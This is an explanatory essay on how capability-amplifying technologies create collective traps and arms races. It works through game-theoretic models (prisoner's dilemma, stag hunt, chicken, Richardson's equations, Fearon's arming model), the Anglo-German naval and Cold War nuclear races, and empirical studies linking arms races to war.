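# How Capability-Amplifying Technologies Create Arms Races and Other Collective Traps

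## What a collective trap is and how a new tool can create one

A capability-amplifying technology is a tool, method or treatment that greatly increases what its user can do. Examples include the rifle, a drug that lets a cyclist climb faster, and a computer program that writes other programs. Many such technologies make people better off. With others, each user has good reason to take up the tool, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had it. The users are then in a collective trap, a stable outcome that is worse for everyone than another available one and that nobody can leave on their own without losing.

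In a collective trap, everyone loses, but no single party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. This can happen even when everyone sees the situation clearly. In ordinary speech, people also use "trap" for bad outcomes that persist because most people misunderstand them or because somebody powerful profits from them.

### Hockey players and their helmets

The standard everyday case is the ice hockey helmet. The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, began with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, whose brain was injured by a hockey stick, and with *Newsweek*'s account of why players still would not wear helmets. The reasons included vanity and fear of ridicule, but many players also believed that a helmet would make them less effective than their opponents. One told the magazine that going bareheaded was foolish, that he did it because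 the others did, and that everybody would comply without complaint if the league required helmets. Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, vowed to wear a helmet whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that he did not.

A column in the Taipei Times (2005), written after Schelling won the Nobel prize in economics, described how hockey players go without helmets when they choose for themselves but nearly always support a rule requiring helmets when they vote in secret.

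Suppose players see and hear slightly better without helmets. The first player to take his off has an edge over opponents who keep theirs on. Once the opponents follow, the edge is gone, but the risk of a fractured skull remains. A player who then puts his helmet back on is protected but plays at a disadvantage, so if he cares enough about winning, he leaves it off. He can still consistently vote for a rule requiring helmets, because the rule would apply to every player at once.

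The bareheaded player's edge is a positional benefit, which comes from being ahead of others and vanishes when they catch up. An absolute benefit is one that a user keeps even when everyone else has the tool. Glasses, for example, help a short-sighted reader just as much when everyone else has a pair. The benefit of weapons is almost entirely positional. According to Game Theory 101's teaching page *Arms Races*, a state benefits from building them only if the other state does not.

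Many cases mix absolute and relative gains, and the proportions can be hard to judge. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* describes public schools that moved the start of the year from late to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for the year-end tests. The author expects every school to follow eventually, and then none will have gained on the others and families will have lost their August holidays. Pupils may still learn something in the extra weeks, which would be an absolute gain.

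### What "stable" means

The stability in the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing only its own. The mathematician John Nash introduced the concept in a one-page paper, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). Giocoli (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium*, writes it as an inequality. Let ŝ be the list of everyone's choices and uᵢ the payoff to party i. Then ŝ is an equilibrium if, for every party i and every alternative sᵢ open to it,

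uᵢ(ŝ) ≥ uᵢ(ŝ₁, …, ŝᵢ₋₁, sᵢ, ŝᵢ₊₁, …, ŝₙ)

On the right-hand side, one party's choice changes while all the others stay fixed. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) gives a test without symbols: if all the parties announced their choices at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. Hockey players who all go without helmets pass this test, provided each of them values the edge more than the protection.

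An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, as the hockey players show, and people do not always end up in one. Holt and Roth note that players in countless experiments have cooperated, at least to some degree, where the equilibrium has all of them refusing. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that no adjustment process meeting a few minimal requirements leads to Nash equilibria in every game. The concept is still useful for finding where trouble lies. If an outcome is not an equilibrium, somebody gains by departing from it, so it is hard to maintain even among people who all prefer it. Holt and Roth report that experiments also support this.

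### The adoption game

Take two parties, A and B. They might be armies, firms, or students sitting the same examination. A new tool appears and each must decide whether to adopt it. Call this the adoption game. Five quantities determine the payoffs:

- *c*, the cost of the tool to its user
- *b*, the absolute benefit
- *g*, the gain from being the only user, which is the positional benefit
- *l*, the loss from being the only one without it
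- *d*, the damage to each side when both have it

If neither adopts, nothing changes and each gets 0.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −*l*, B gets *g* + *b* − *c* |
| A adopts | A gets *g* + *b* − *c*, B gets −*l* | each gets *b* − *c* − *d* |

For shared adoption to be a trap, it must first of all be worse than shared abstention. That means *b* − *c* − *d* < 0, or, turned round, *c* + *d* − *b* > 0. The quantity *c* + *d* − *b* is the net harm of shared adoption. It must also be the case that neither side gains by giving up the tool alone. A side that does so, while its rival keeps the tool, goes from *b* − *c* − *d* to −*l*. It has no reason to make that move as long as *b* − *c* − *d* ≥ −*l*, which is to say *c* + *d* − *b* ≤ *l*. Put together, the condition for a trap is

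0 < *c* + *d* − *b* ≤ *l*

(If the net harm exactly equals *l*, a side that leaves neither gains nor loses, so equality is the borderline case.)

The loss *l* therefore sets a ceiling on how bad a trap can be. With *l* = 6, two sides can be stuck anywhere up to six units below where they started. If a side without the tool would be conquered, *l* is enormous and almost any amount of shared misery is stable. Milder versions occur in consumer markets. In *Negative Externalities, Competition, and Consumer Choice*, Nagler (2010) studied purchases that do more harm to people who do not make the same purchase. A heavy car is an example, since it protects its own occupants and endangers those in small cars it hits. Nagler also found that price effects can make sales of such a product fall as the harm to others rises, so the adoption game simplifies by treating *c* as fixed.

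The gain *g* does not appear in the condition. The two sides may have adopted the tool in the hope of an advantage, but once both have it, neither has an advantage, and they keep using it to avoid the loss that would follow from going without.

### One tool, several games

A purely positional tool might have *g* = 5, *c* = 2, *l* = 6, *d* = 1 and *b* = 0. A sole adopter gets 5 + 0 − 2 = 3, and the side without the tool gets −6. If both adopt, each gets 0 − 2 − 1 = −3. A does better by adopting whether B abstains (3 against 0) or adopts (−3 against −6), and the same is true for B. So both adopt and get −3 each, when they would have got 0 if neither had adopted. The net harm is 3, well under the ceiling of 6.

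This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the harmful choice is best for each side whatever the other does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, devised the game in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor tempts each of two prisoners to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general pattern as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone (here 3), the reward for mutual restraint (0), the punishment for mutual defection (−3) and the "sucker" payoff (−6). Each side needs to know only its own payoffs, so better information about the other's intentions would not change its choice.

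If *g* falls to 1 and nothing else changes, a sole adopter gets 1 − 2 = −1. The trap remains, since it doesn't depend on *g*, but shared abstention is now an equilibrium too, because a side that adopts alone falls from 0 to −1. The game has become a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, and which one results depends on how much the sides trust each other. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *p*, adopting gives A an expected payoff of −3*p* − (1 − *p*), or −1 − 2*p*, and abstaining gives −6*p*. Adopting is therefore better for A whenever *p* exceeds one quarter. This means both sides can end up armed even if both prefer mutual restraint and each thinks the other will probably abstain.

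The game becomes Chicken if *g* returns to 5 and *d* rises to 6, which makes shared use of the tool ruinous. A sole adopter gets 3 and the other side gets −6, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but if both adopt, each gets −8. Each side wants to press ahead, but both do worst if neither yields, like two drivers racing towards each other to see who swerves. The net harm of 8 exceeds the ceiling of 6, so shared adoption is not stable and the trap condition fails. Even so, in the stable outcomes one side has the tool and the other gets −6, and each side has a motive to look as if it will never yield. In another equilibrium, each side adopts at random with probability 3/5. Both then adopt 36% of the time, and each side's expected payoff is −3.6, which is worse than in the prisoner's dilemma.

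In the last case, *d* is 1 again and the tool also does some good in its own right, with *b* = 4. A sole adopter gets 7, and if both adopt, each gets 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. Adopting is still best whatever the other side does, but both sides end up better off than they began, so the net harm is −1 and there is no trap.

| Numbers (with *c* = 2, *l* = 6) | Sole adopter | Side without | Both adopt | Stable outcomes | Game |
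|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 5, *d* = 1, *b* = 0 | 3 | −6 | −3 each | both adopt | prisoner's dilemma |
| *g* = 1, *d* = 1, *b* = 0 | −1 | −6 | −3 each | both adopt; neither adopts | stag hunt |
| *g* = 5, *d* = 6, *b* = 0 | 3 | −6 | −8 each | one adopts (or both choose at random) | chicken |
| *g* = 5, *d* = 1, *b* = 4 | 7 | −6 | 1 each | both adopt | no trap |

An observer would see the same behavior in the top and bottom rows. In both, a tool appears, each side hurries to get it, and nobody gives it up. A rush to adopt a tool is therefore not evidence that it is harmless or that it is ruinous. The same tool can be either, depending on what it does for people once everybody has it.

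A small absolute benefit does not always help either. If *b* rises from 0 to 2 in the stag hunt, a sole adopter gets 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so restraint is no longer stable. Shared adoption gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which is still worse than 0, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Shared adoption does less harm than before (−1 instead of −3), but trust alone can no longer prevent it. It is better than no adoption only if *b* exceeds *c* + *d*, which is 3 in this example.

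Schelling reached a similar set of games by dividing a large population into two equal blocs and asking how each would respond to the other. He found the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken, and a game in which restraint is each bloc's best choice whatever the other does. The adoption game also produces the last of these when *g* = 1, *d* = 6 and *b* = 0. A side then does worse by adopting, whatever the other side does, so neither adopts the tool.

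The way out of a collective trap depends on which game people are in. Schelling distinguished better outcomes that hold by themselves once people expect them from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each party's choice depend on everyone else's. The better outcome in a stag hunt is self-enforcing. The economists Heal and Kunreuther showed that where choices reinforce one another and one of several equilibria is better for everybody, a tipping process can move a population from a worse equilibrium to the better one. A one-off prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium to tip into. The hockey players' remarks fit either game. The player who went bareheaded because the others did might have needed only a believable assurance that they would all wear helmets next season. A player who thought his helmet reduced his scoring would have taken it off again after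 the first game unless a rule required it.

### Where the idea came from

Thomas Hobbes described this kind of trap in *Leviathan* (1651), long before anyone modeled it mathematically. He argued that, with no common power over them, even people content with what they have must seek more power, because otherwise they cannot hold out against those who want more. His remedy was a sovereign able to compel everyone.

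The biologist Garrett Hardin made the version with many parties famous. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, opened with the nuclear arms race, which two scientists had described as a dilemma of rising military power and falling national security with no technical solution. He then turned to a pasture open to all, an example he credited to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds one animal gets nearly all of the gain, about +1. The harm from overgrazing is about −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everybody else. Hardin's main subject was population, and he wanted to limit the freedom to have children, but the pasture example has had a much wider influence than that proposal. In a later article for Econlib, he wrote of ruin in an "unmanaged" commons, which is a narrower claim, since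 herdsmen who can agree on grazing rules and enforce them face different incentives.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) grouped many such cases under the name Moloch, after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Ruby and Ravid's *Moloch* lists his examples, which include the prisoner's dilemma, agriculture, arms races, education and government corruption. In each case, according to Alexander, a competitor finds a way to gain an edge by sacrificing some other value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest disappear. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. In the adoption game, this means that *g* has vanished while *c* and *d* remain.

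In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each also pollutes the water enough to cost every farm $1 a month, so with no filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, every farm makes $700. But a farmer who switches his off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, so he makes $999, and the others have the same incentive to switch theirs off. Schelling had suggested asking how large a group must be in such situations before its members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. For the lake, the answer is 301 farms. Each member of a filter pact that size would make $1 a month instead of nothing, but could make another $299 by breaking the pact.

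Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that all this is too pessimistic because it assumes completely selfish people, and suggests that 95% selfishness would be enough to change the picture. This can be checked roughly by treating the remaining 5% as the weight each party gives to the others' payoffs. It helps somewhat in the stag hunt, where the suspicion needed to set off arming rises from 25% to about 31%. It makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma above, where restraint becomes the better choice only once each side cares half as much about its rival as about itself. On the lake, a farmer would have to count his neighbours' losses at about 30% of his own. Holt and Roth report that people in experiments often cooperate, so Nintil is right that pure selfishness describes them poorly, but 5% is too small a correction for most of these cases.

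## Arms races: how each side's build-up drives the other's

In the adoption game, each side decides once whether to adopt a tool. But armies and navies grow over years, so each side can see what the other has bought before deciding what to buy next. In an arms race, each side buys largely in response to the other. Whether the build-up stops by itself, and at what level, depends on how strongly the two sides react and on what they could do with the weapons.

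### Richardson's equations

The first mathematical model of an arms race came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist who had driven ambulances in the First World War. Let *x* be one side's level of arms and *y* the other's. Richardson wrote

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two stocks grow. The term *ky* represents fear: the more the other side has, the faster this one builds, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term −*ax* is the drag from expense and fatigue, which grows with a side's own arms. The constant *g* stands for grievance or ambition, meaning whatever would make the side build even if neither had any weapons. It is negative where goodwill prevails. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* do the same jobs for the second side. (These letters are Richardson's own. Three of them, *b*, *g*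 and *l*, also occur in the adoption game, where they mean other things.)

The build-up comes to rest when both speeds are zero, so that *ax* = *ky* + *g* and *by* = *lx* + *h*. Solving the pair gives

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*) / (*ab* − *kl*)

To see whether the two sides would stay there, suppose the second side acquires one extra unit. The first side's resting level then rises by *k*/*a*. The second side responds to that rise, and its own resting level goes up by *l*/*b* for each unit, so the original unit comes back as *kl*/*ab* units. If this number is below one, each echo is smaller than the one before and the disturbance dies out. If it is above one, each echo is larger. The resting point is therefore stable only when *ab* > *kl*, that is, when fatigue outweighs fear. (In matrix terms, the system has trace −(*a* + *b*), which is always negative, and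 determinant *ab* − *kl*, so it is stable exactly when the determinant is positive.)

If *a* = *b* = 1, *g* = *h* = 1 and both reaction strengths are 0.5, then *kl* is 0.25 and each side settles at 1.5/0.75 = 2. Grievance alone would take each side to 1, so half of its arms are a response to the rival's. If *t* counts years, each side starting from nothing reaches about 1.8 after five years and then hardly changes.

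With the same grievances but a reaction strength of 1.2, *kl* is 1.44 and the formula puts the resting point at −5, which no real stock of weapons can reach. Each side's arms then follow 5(e^(0.2*t*) − 1), which gives about 9 after five years, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty. Strong reactions can also drive disarmament. If *g* and *h* were −1 instead, two sides would disarm completely if both started below 5, but would still race without limit if both started above it.

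Richardson compared the model with defence spending in the years before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase grew from about £6 million to £50 million, roughly in line with the total. The model's unstable case predicts this pattern, but the data cover only four yearly increases, and a general expectation of war would have produced much the same curve.

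### The security dilemma

Richardson's fear terms describe how a government reacts to a rival's weapons but do not explain why a sensible government would react that way. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in a 1978 article. The steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. A government may buy artillery only to defend its own territory. Its neighbour cannot be sure of that, so it buys artillery too, and the first government then faces a better-armed neighbour. Jervis argued that the problem is worst where attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

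Jervis modelled this as a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides. Two rational sides who both know this should be able to agree on restraint, but Jervis argued that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that even without such misunderstanding, a small chance that the other side is truly aggressive can be enough to cause a spiral.

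Their game fits the adoption game's letters, with *b* and *d* set to zero. Arming costs *c*, arming alone brings a gain *g*, and being the only one unarmed brings a loss *l*. The new element is that each side knows its own *c* and not the other's. Costs here include political and moral ones, so a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a low *c*. If the other side arms with probability *p*, arming yields (1 − *p*)*g* − *c* and abstaining yields −*pl*, so a side arms when

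*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*g* + *pl*

Suppose *l* = 10, *g* = 0.1, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only sides with a cost below 0.1, or 1.25% of possible opponents, want to arm regardless of what the other does. But everyone knows that these sides exist and will arm. With *p* at 1.25%, any side with a cost up to 0.22 does better to arm as a precaution, which raises the share that arms to 2.8%. That raises the threshold to 0.38 and the share to 4.7%. After eight steps of reasoning the share is 24%, and after fifteen it is 100%. Every side therefore arms, although nearly all would have preferred that neither side did.

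Baliga and Sjöström show that, in general, fear spreads to everyone, however small *g* is, if *F*(*c*) × *l* ≥ *c* at every level of cost, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a side's cost is *c* or less. They call this the multiplier condition. It fails when low-cost sides are too rare to keep the fear spreading. If the probability in the example were (*c*/8)² instead of *c*/8, the reasoning would stall almost at once, and there would be an equilibrium in which only about one side in 6,000 arms, though universal arming would remain an equilibrium too. The number of slightly hostile governments therefore matters as well as the number of very hostile ones, because fear of the very hostile leads the slightly hostile to arm, which in turn frightens the peaceful majority.

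### Whether talking helps

Talking may not stop this cycle. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that in a game of this kind, each side wants the other to hold back, whether or not it plans to hold back itself. An aggressor would therefore promise restraint too.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which free, unenforceable messages bring the probability of an arms race close to zero, provided that the most aggressive types are rare enough. Each side first calls itself a "dove" or a "hawk". The peaceful majority say "dove", and so do the most aggressive, who hope to arm against an unarmed opponent. Those in between, who are fairly tough, say "hawk". If both sides say "hawk", each learns that the other is tough but still open to agreement, and neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful types don't arm, and accept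 the small risk that their opponent is aggressive.

The fairly tough are willing to say "hawk" because they care most about matching the other side's action, and this message removes all doubt about what the other side will do. By identifying themselves, they also leave the pool of doves, which breaks the chain of fear in the middle. Talk has no such effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides want to arm whatever they hear. Baliga and Sjöström add that their result does not apply to decisions about starting a war if striking first brings a large advantage.

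Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, had 160 people at the University of Birmingham play the game once, for money, against an anonymous partner. One in ten had payoffs that made arming the best choice whatever their partner did, four in ten had fairly tough payoffs, and half had peaceful ones. The instructions called the choices X and Y and did not mention weapons. Without communication, 22 of 40 people armed when the multiplier condition failed and 26 of 40 when it held. When partners could first exchange written messages, 3 of 40 armed whether or not the condition held.

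Talk had a very large effect, and the three players who armed are about the number we would expect to have aggressive payoffs. Khan's players could write whatever they liked, though, which leaves more room for persuasion than a choice between two words. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the spread of fear. The gap between 22 and 26 could easily be due to chance, and Khan suggests that the long chain of reasoning may be too much for people. Another possible explanation is the payoffs Khan chose. In the version where fear was supposed to spread to everyone, a peaceful player who expected all the tougher ones to arm would lose an average of 5.5 points whether they armed or abstained, so in theory that player had no reason to prefer either.

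The order of events also seems to matter. According to Khan, Charness (1998) tested Aumann's doubt directly and found that messages produced cooperation when players sent them before choosing, and that behaviour changed when players chose first and wrote the message afterwards. Governments that open talks after they have begun a building programme are closer to the second case.

Sides that don't trust each other's words can still learn from each other's actions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled two rounds of play, with lower stakes in the first. A peaceful side gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other side exploits it. A hostile side gets 2 from exploiting the other and 1 from mutual cooperation, with the other payoffs unchanged. In a single round, a peaceful side should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at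 least 50% likely to be peaceful. With two rounds, a peaceful side that thinks the chance is only 20% will still risk cooperating in the first if that round carries between 40% and about 67% of the stakes of the second. A hostile side will not cooperate in that range, so the first move reveals which is which. Below 40%, a hostile side gains by pretending to be peaceful, and above 67%, a peaceful side won't take the risk. Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other, because some such range exists however low the trust.

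*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment in which players could not talk. As predicted, peaceful players recognised each other best at intermediate stakes, but they cooperated much less often than the model predicted. Low initial trust also made reassurance considerably harder, although in theory players needed only to start with smaller stakes. Even the clearest signals left them with considerable doubt. Yoder and Haynes take this as partial support for offensive realism, the view that states must assume the worst about one another. They argue that this view fails as an account of what rational states should do but may describe how people behave.

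### Where a build-up stops

In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) argued that every older model left out something essential. In Richardson's equations, neither side makes a choice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the sides choose whether to arm but can never use their weapons, so a side that loses one round can always retaliate in the next, whereas a conquered country could not. Other models allowed attacks, but either assumed that weapons vanished after each period or allowed only one round of building.

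Fearon's own model has all three features. In each period two states decide whether to build one unit of arms, see what the other has built, and decide whether to attack. The units accumulate. In the simplest version an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many units as the defender, so a high *m* means defence is easy. Both states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other adds none. With *a* units each, that requires *a* + 1 < *ma*, so they stop when *a* reaches the first whole number above 1/(*m* − 1).

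| Superiority an attacker needs (*m*) | Units each side builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

As *m* approaches 1, the race never ends. Secrecy also prolongs it, because the more a state can build before its rival notices, the more arms both will have before they feel safe enough to stop.

On this account, arming keeps the peace between equals, and a state that fell behind would risk being attacked. Arming is still a collective trap, because both states would be better off with no arms if they could commit to not building or attacking. They cannot agree on a lower level of arms, since at any lower level one of them could build quickly and win. Fearon sees more promise in agreements that make it harder to build in secret, because they lower the level at which the build-up stops.

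States may go to war before they have enough weapons to be safe if building them costs too much. Fearon works through a case in a richer version of the model, where the chance of winning rises smoothly with a state's share of the weapons. A unit costs half of a period's income, and a conqueror gains 80% of the loser's value. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of forces, the states build three units each and stop. If the odds equal the square of that ratio, so a small lead matters more, each state needs six units to be safe, and states that start with three or fewer would rather fight at even odds than pay for the build-up.

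When one state wants conquest and the other only safety, neither can be certain what the other will build. In Fearon's examples, the defender usually arms and the would-be conqueror gives up, and war follows in fewer than 2% of cases. But war becomes more likely if both build in the first round. In one example, the risk rises from 0.5% at the outset to 46% once each side has a unit of arms. Fearon assumes that the states know each other's aims, which rules out the fear that Baliga and Sjöström describe. He also leaves out any advantage from striking first.

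### Battleships, 1906 to 1914

The naval race between Britain and Germany is the classic case. Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900, when Britain's lead in battleships looked out of reach. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four. Its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most of them. Navies soon counted only ships of the new type when comparing fleets, so Britain's dozens of older battleships lost much of their value and Germany could compete from a nearly equal position.

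Britain had reason to build the ship, even though doing so might seem to have thrown away its own advantage. The United States and Japan were already working on ships with a similar armament, and a navy that waited risked being the one without them. The harm from being left without them is the loss *l* in the adoption game, and it was enormous for an island that imported much of its food.

Both sides then reacted much as Richardson's fear terms suggest. Germany decided in 1908 to lay down four large ships a year. Britain feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted, and ordered eight in its 1909 programme. British naval spending rose from a little over £31 million in 1907–08 to about £50 million just before the war, and Germany's rose from about £14 million to £23 million. By August 1914 Britain had roughly 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns) in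 service, and Germany had 17 or 18.

The naval race slowed, though, rather than running away. From 1912 Germany ordered only two or three large ships a year and gave priority to its army, and in 1913 its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, said he could accept a British lead of about 16 to 10. Fatigue had begun to outweigh fear, at least on the German side. The race had been going for years and was close to its end when Germany rejected a British offer to pause building in 1912, although Baliga and Sjöström describe that rejection as the trigger for an arms race. War came in 1914 from a crisis in the Balkans, when armies on the continent were still growing fast. The naval race contributed less directly than the models describe, by helping to make Britain and Germany enemies.

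### Warheads, 1950 to 1986

The nuclear build-up was larger and fits the equations less well. Rounded, the commonly used estimates of the two stockpiles are these:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,000 | 6,100 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

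Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) also put the joint total at its 1986 peak at more than 60,000 warheads. The United States added about 16,000 warheads between 1955 and 1960, while the Soviet Union added 1,400. Between 1965 and 1986 the Soviet Union added 34,000 and the American total fell. If each side had simply reacted to the other's stockpile, the American total should have grown slowly in the 1950s and quickly in the 1970s. The Soviet build-up looks more like a reaction, with a delay of ten to twenty years.

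Warhead totals are an incomplete measure of the competition. In the 1970s the United States was retiring short-range and air-defence weapons while fitting several warheads to each long-range missile, so its ability to hit Soviet territory grew even as its total number of warheads fell. The early American surge was also partly a response to the Soviet army, which American planners meant to offset with nuclear weapons, so Richardson's *y* would have to include that army.

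Fearon's stopping rule also has trouble explaining the superpowers' nuclear build-up. No lead in warheads lets a country conquer a rival that can still destroy its cities, so *m* ought to be very high and the build-up should have ended early. Britain, France and China did stop at a few hundred warheads each during the Cold War. The superpowers may have built tens of thousands because each feared losing most of its weapons in a surprise attack, a danger that Fearon's model leaves out. Pressure from arms manufacturers and rivalry between the armed services are other possible explanations, and neither requires a foreign opponent to react.

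### Do arms races lead to war?

Two cases can't settle whether arms races lead to war, and these two had different outcomes, since the nuclear race did not end in war between the rivals. Political scientists have therefore counted disputes. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, fitted curves to the major powers' arms spending to identify disputes that followed a rapid build-up, then checked which had become wars. He found an almost perfect association between the build-ups and war. Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's index in 1983. He also objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which supplied most of the positive cases, and that the method could mistake one side's build-up for a race. Diehl's own count showed a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the competing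 measures on each set of disputes and found a positive and significant link in every combination, with or without the contested pairs from the world wars. The last row below comes from one of the combinations that used Diehl's measure.

| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
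| Sample, 1997 | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's figures, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if it followed an arms race. But nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars began without a preceding arms race. Sample's later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), found the link in disputes between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one.

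All of these counts start with disputes, where deterrence has already failed, so they would miss any disputes that arms races prevented. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) addressed this problem by first identifying arms races among long-standing rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arming usually deters.

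The arming may not have caused the wars, because states arm when they expect to fight, and a quarrel over territory can produce both the build-up and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by calling for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Comparing rivals with other rivals removes some of the difference between hostile and friendly pairs, but both sides may still arm fastest in rivalries that are about to turn violent.

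In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied military spending and conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. They found no increase in conflict in the first few years after a country raised its military budget. Countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, and ten years after a 12% rise in spending, that likelihood was about half a percentage point lower, a relative drop of about 2%. They argue that this estimate, if anything, understates how much spending reduces conflict, because countries that expect a war spend more beforehand.

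This contradicts Sample less than it seems to. Most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars, which account for nearly all of the decline, and a government that outspends its rebels is not in a race with another state. For pairs of countries, Benmelech and Monteiro found that higher joint spending had no clear effect on direct fighting, and they found a decline only when they also counted support for each other's enemies. The same 12% rise went with a 3.6% fall in the long-run risk of conflict for democracies but a 0.84% increase for autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro take this difference as a sign that the purpose of a build-up matters, but a worried neighbour usually has to guess at that purpose.

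## When a weapon rewards striking first

Two rivals with equal forces can be safe from each other or in constant danger, depending on what their weapons can do. Fixed coastal guns protect a harbour but cannot cross the sea. Bombers that can wreck the other side's airfields in one morning favour whoever takes off first, and both sides know this. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. A first-strike advantage is how much more likely a side is to win if it attacks first than if it is attacked first.

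### Telling attack from defence

Jervis, who developed the idea of the security dilemma, separated two meanings of "attack has the advantage". The first is about spending: if a side can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, each reaction is smaller than the last and an arms race settles down. The second is about a crisis, when each side must choose between attacking and waiting with the forces it already has. He then combined whether attack or defence has the advantage with whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, which gives four cases.

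| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the two apart | The most dangerous case: a state can protect itself only by threatening its neighbours | The security dilemma remains, but states with roughly equal forces can all be fairly safe |
| Observers can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show their aims by what they buy, but conquest is possible and pure defence may cost too much | The safest case: peaceful states buy defences, and a state that buys anything else gives warning |

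Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, since they can't be used until enemy planes come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advancing troops.

Governments also misjudge whether attack or defense has the advantage. Prussia's short wars under Bismarck convinced most European leaders that whoever attacked fastest would win the next war. They acted on that belief in 1914, and trenches and machine guns stalled every offensive in the west for years. The French and British drew the opposite lesson and expected another stalemate in 1940, but German tanks broke through in weeks.

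### How large an advantage rules out peace

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon worked out when a first-strike advantage makes peace impossible. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and A's peacetime share is *x*. A wins a war with probability *p*F if it attacks first, and with a lower probability *p*S if B does. The winner takes everything, and fighting costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B whoever wins.

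A can expect *p*F − *c*A from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at least that much. B can expect 1 − *p*S − *c*B from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if 1 − *x* is at least that much, which means that *x* can be at most *p*S + *c*B. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

*p*F − *p*S ≤ *c*A + *c*B

The first-strike advantage, in other words, must be no larger than the combined costs of war.

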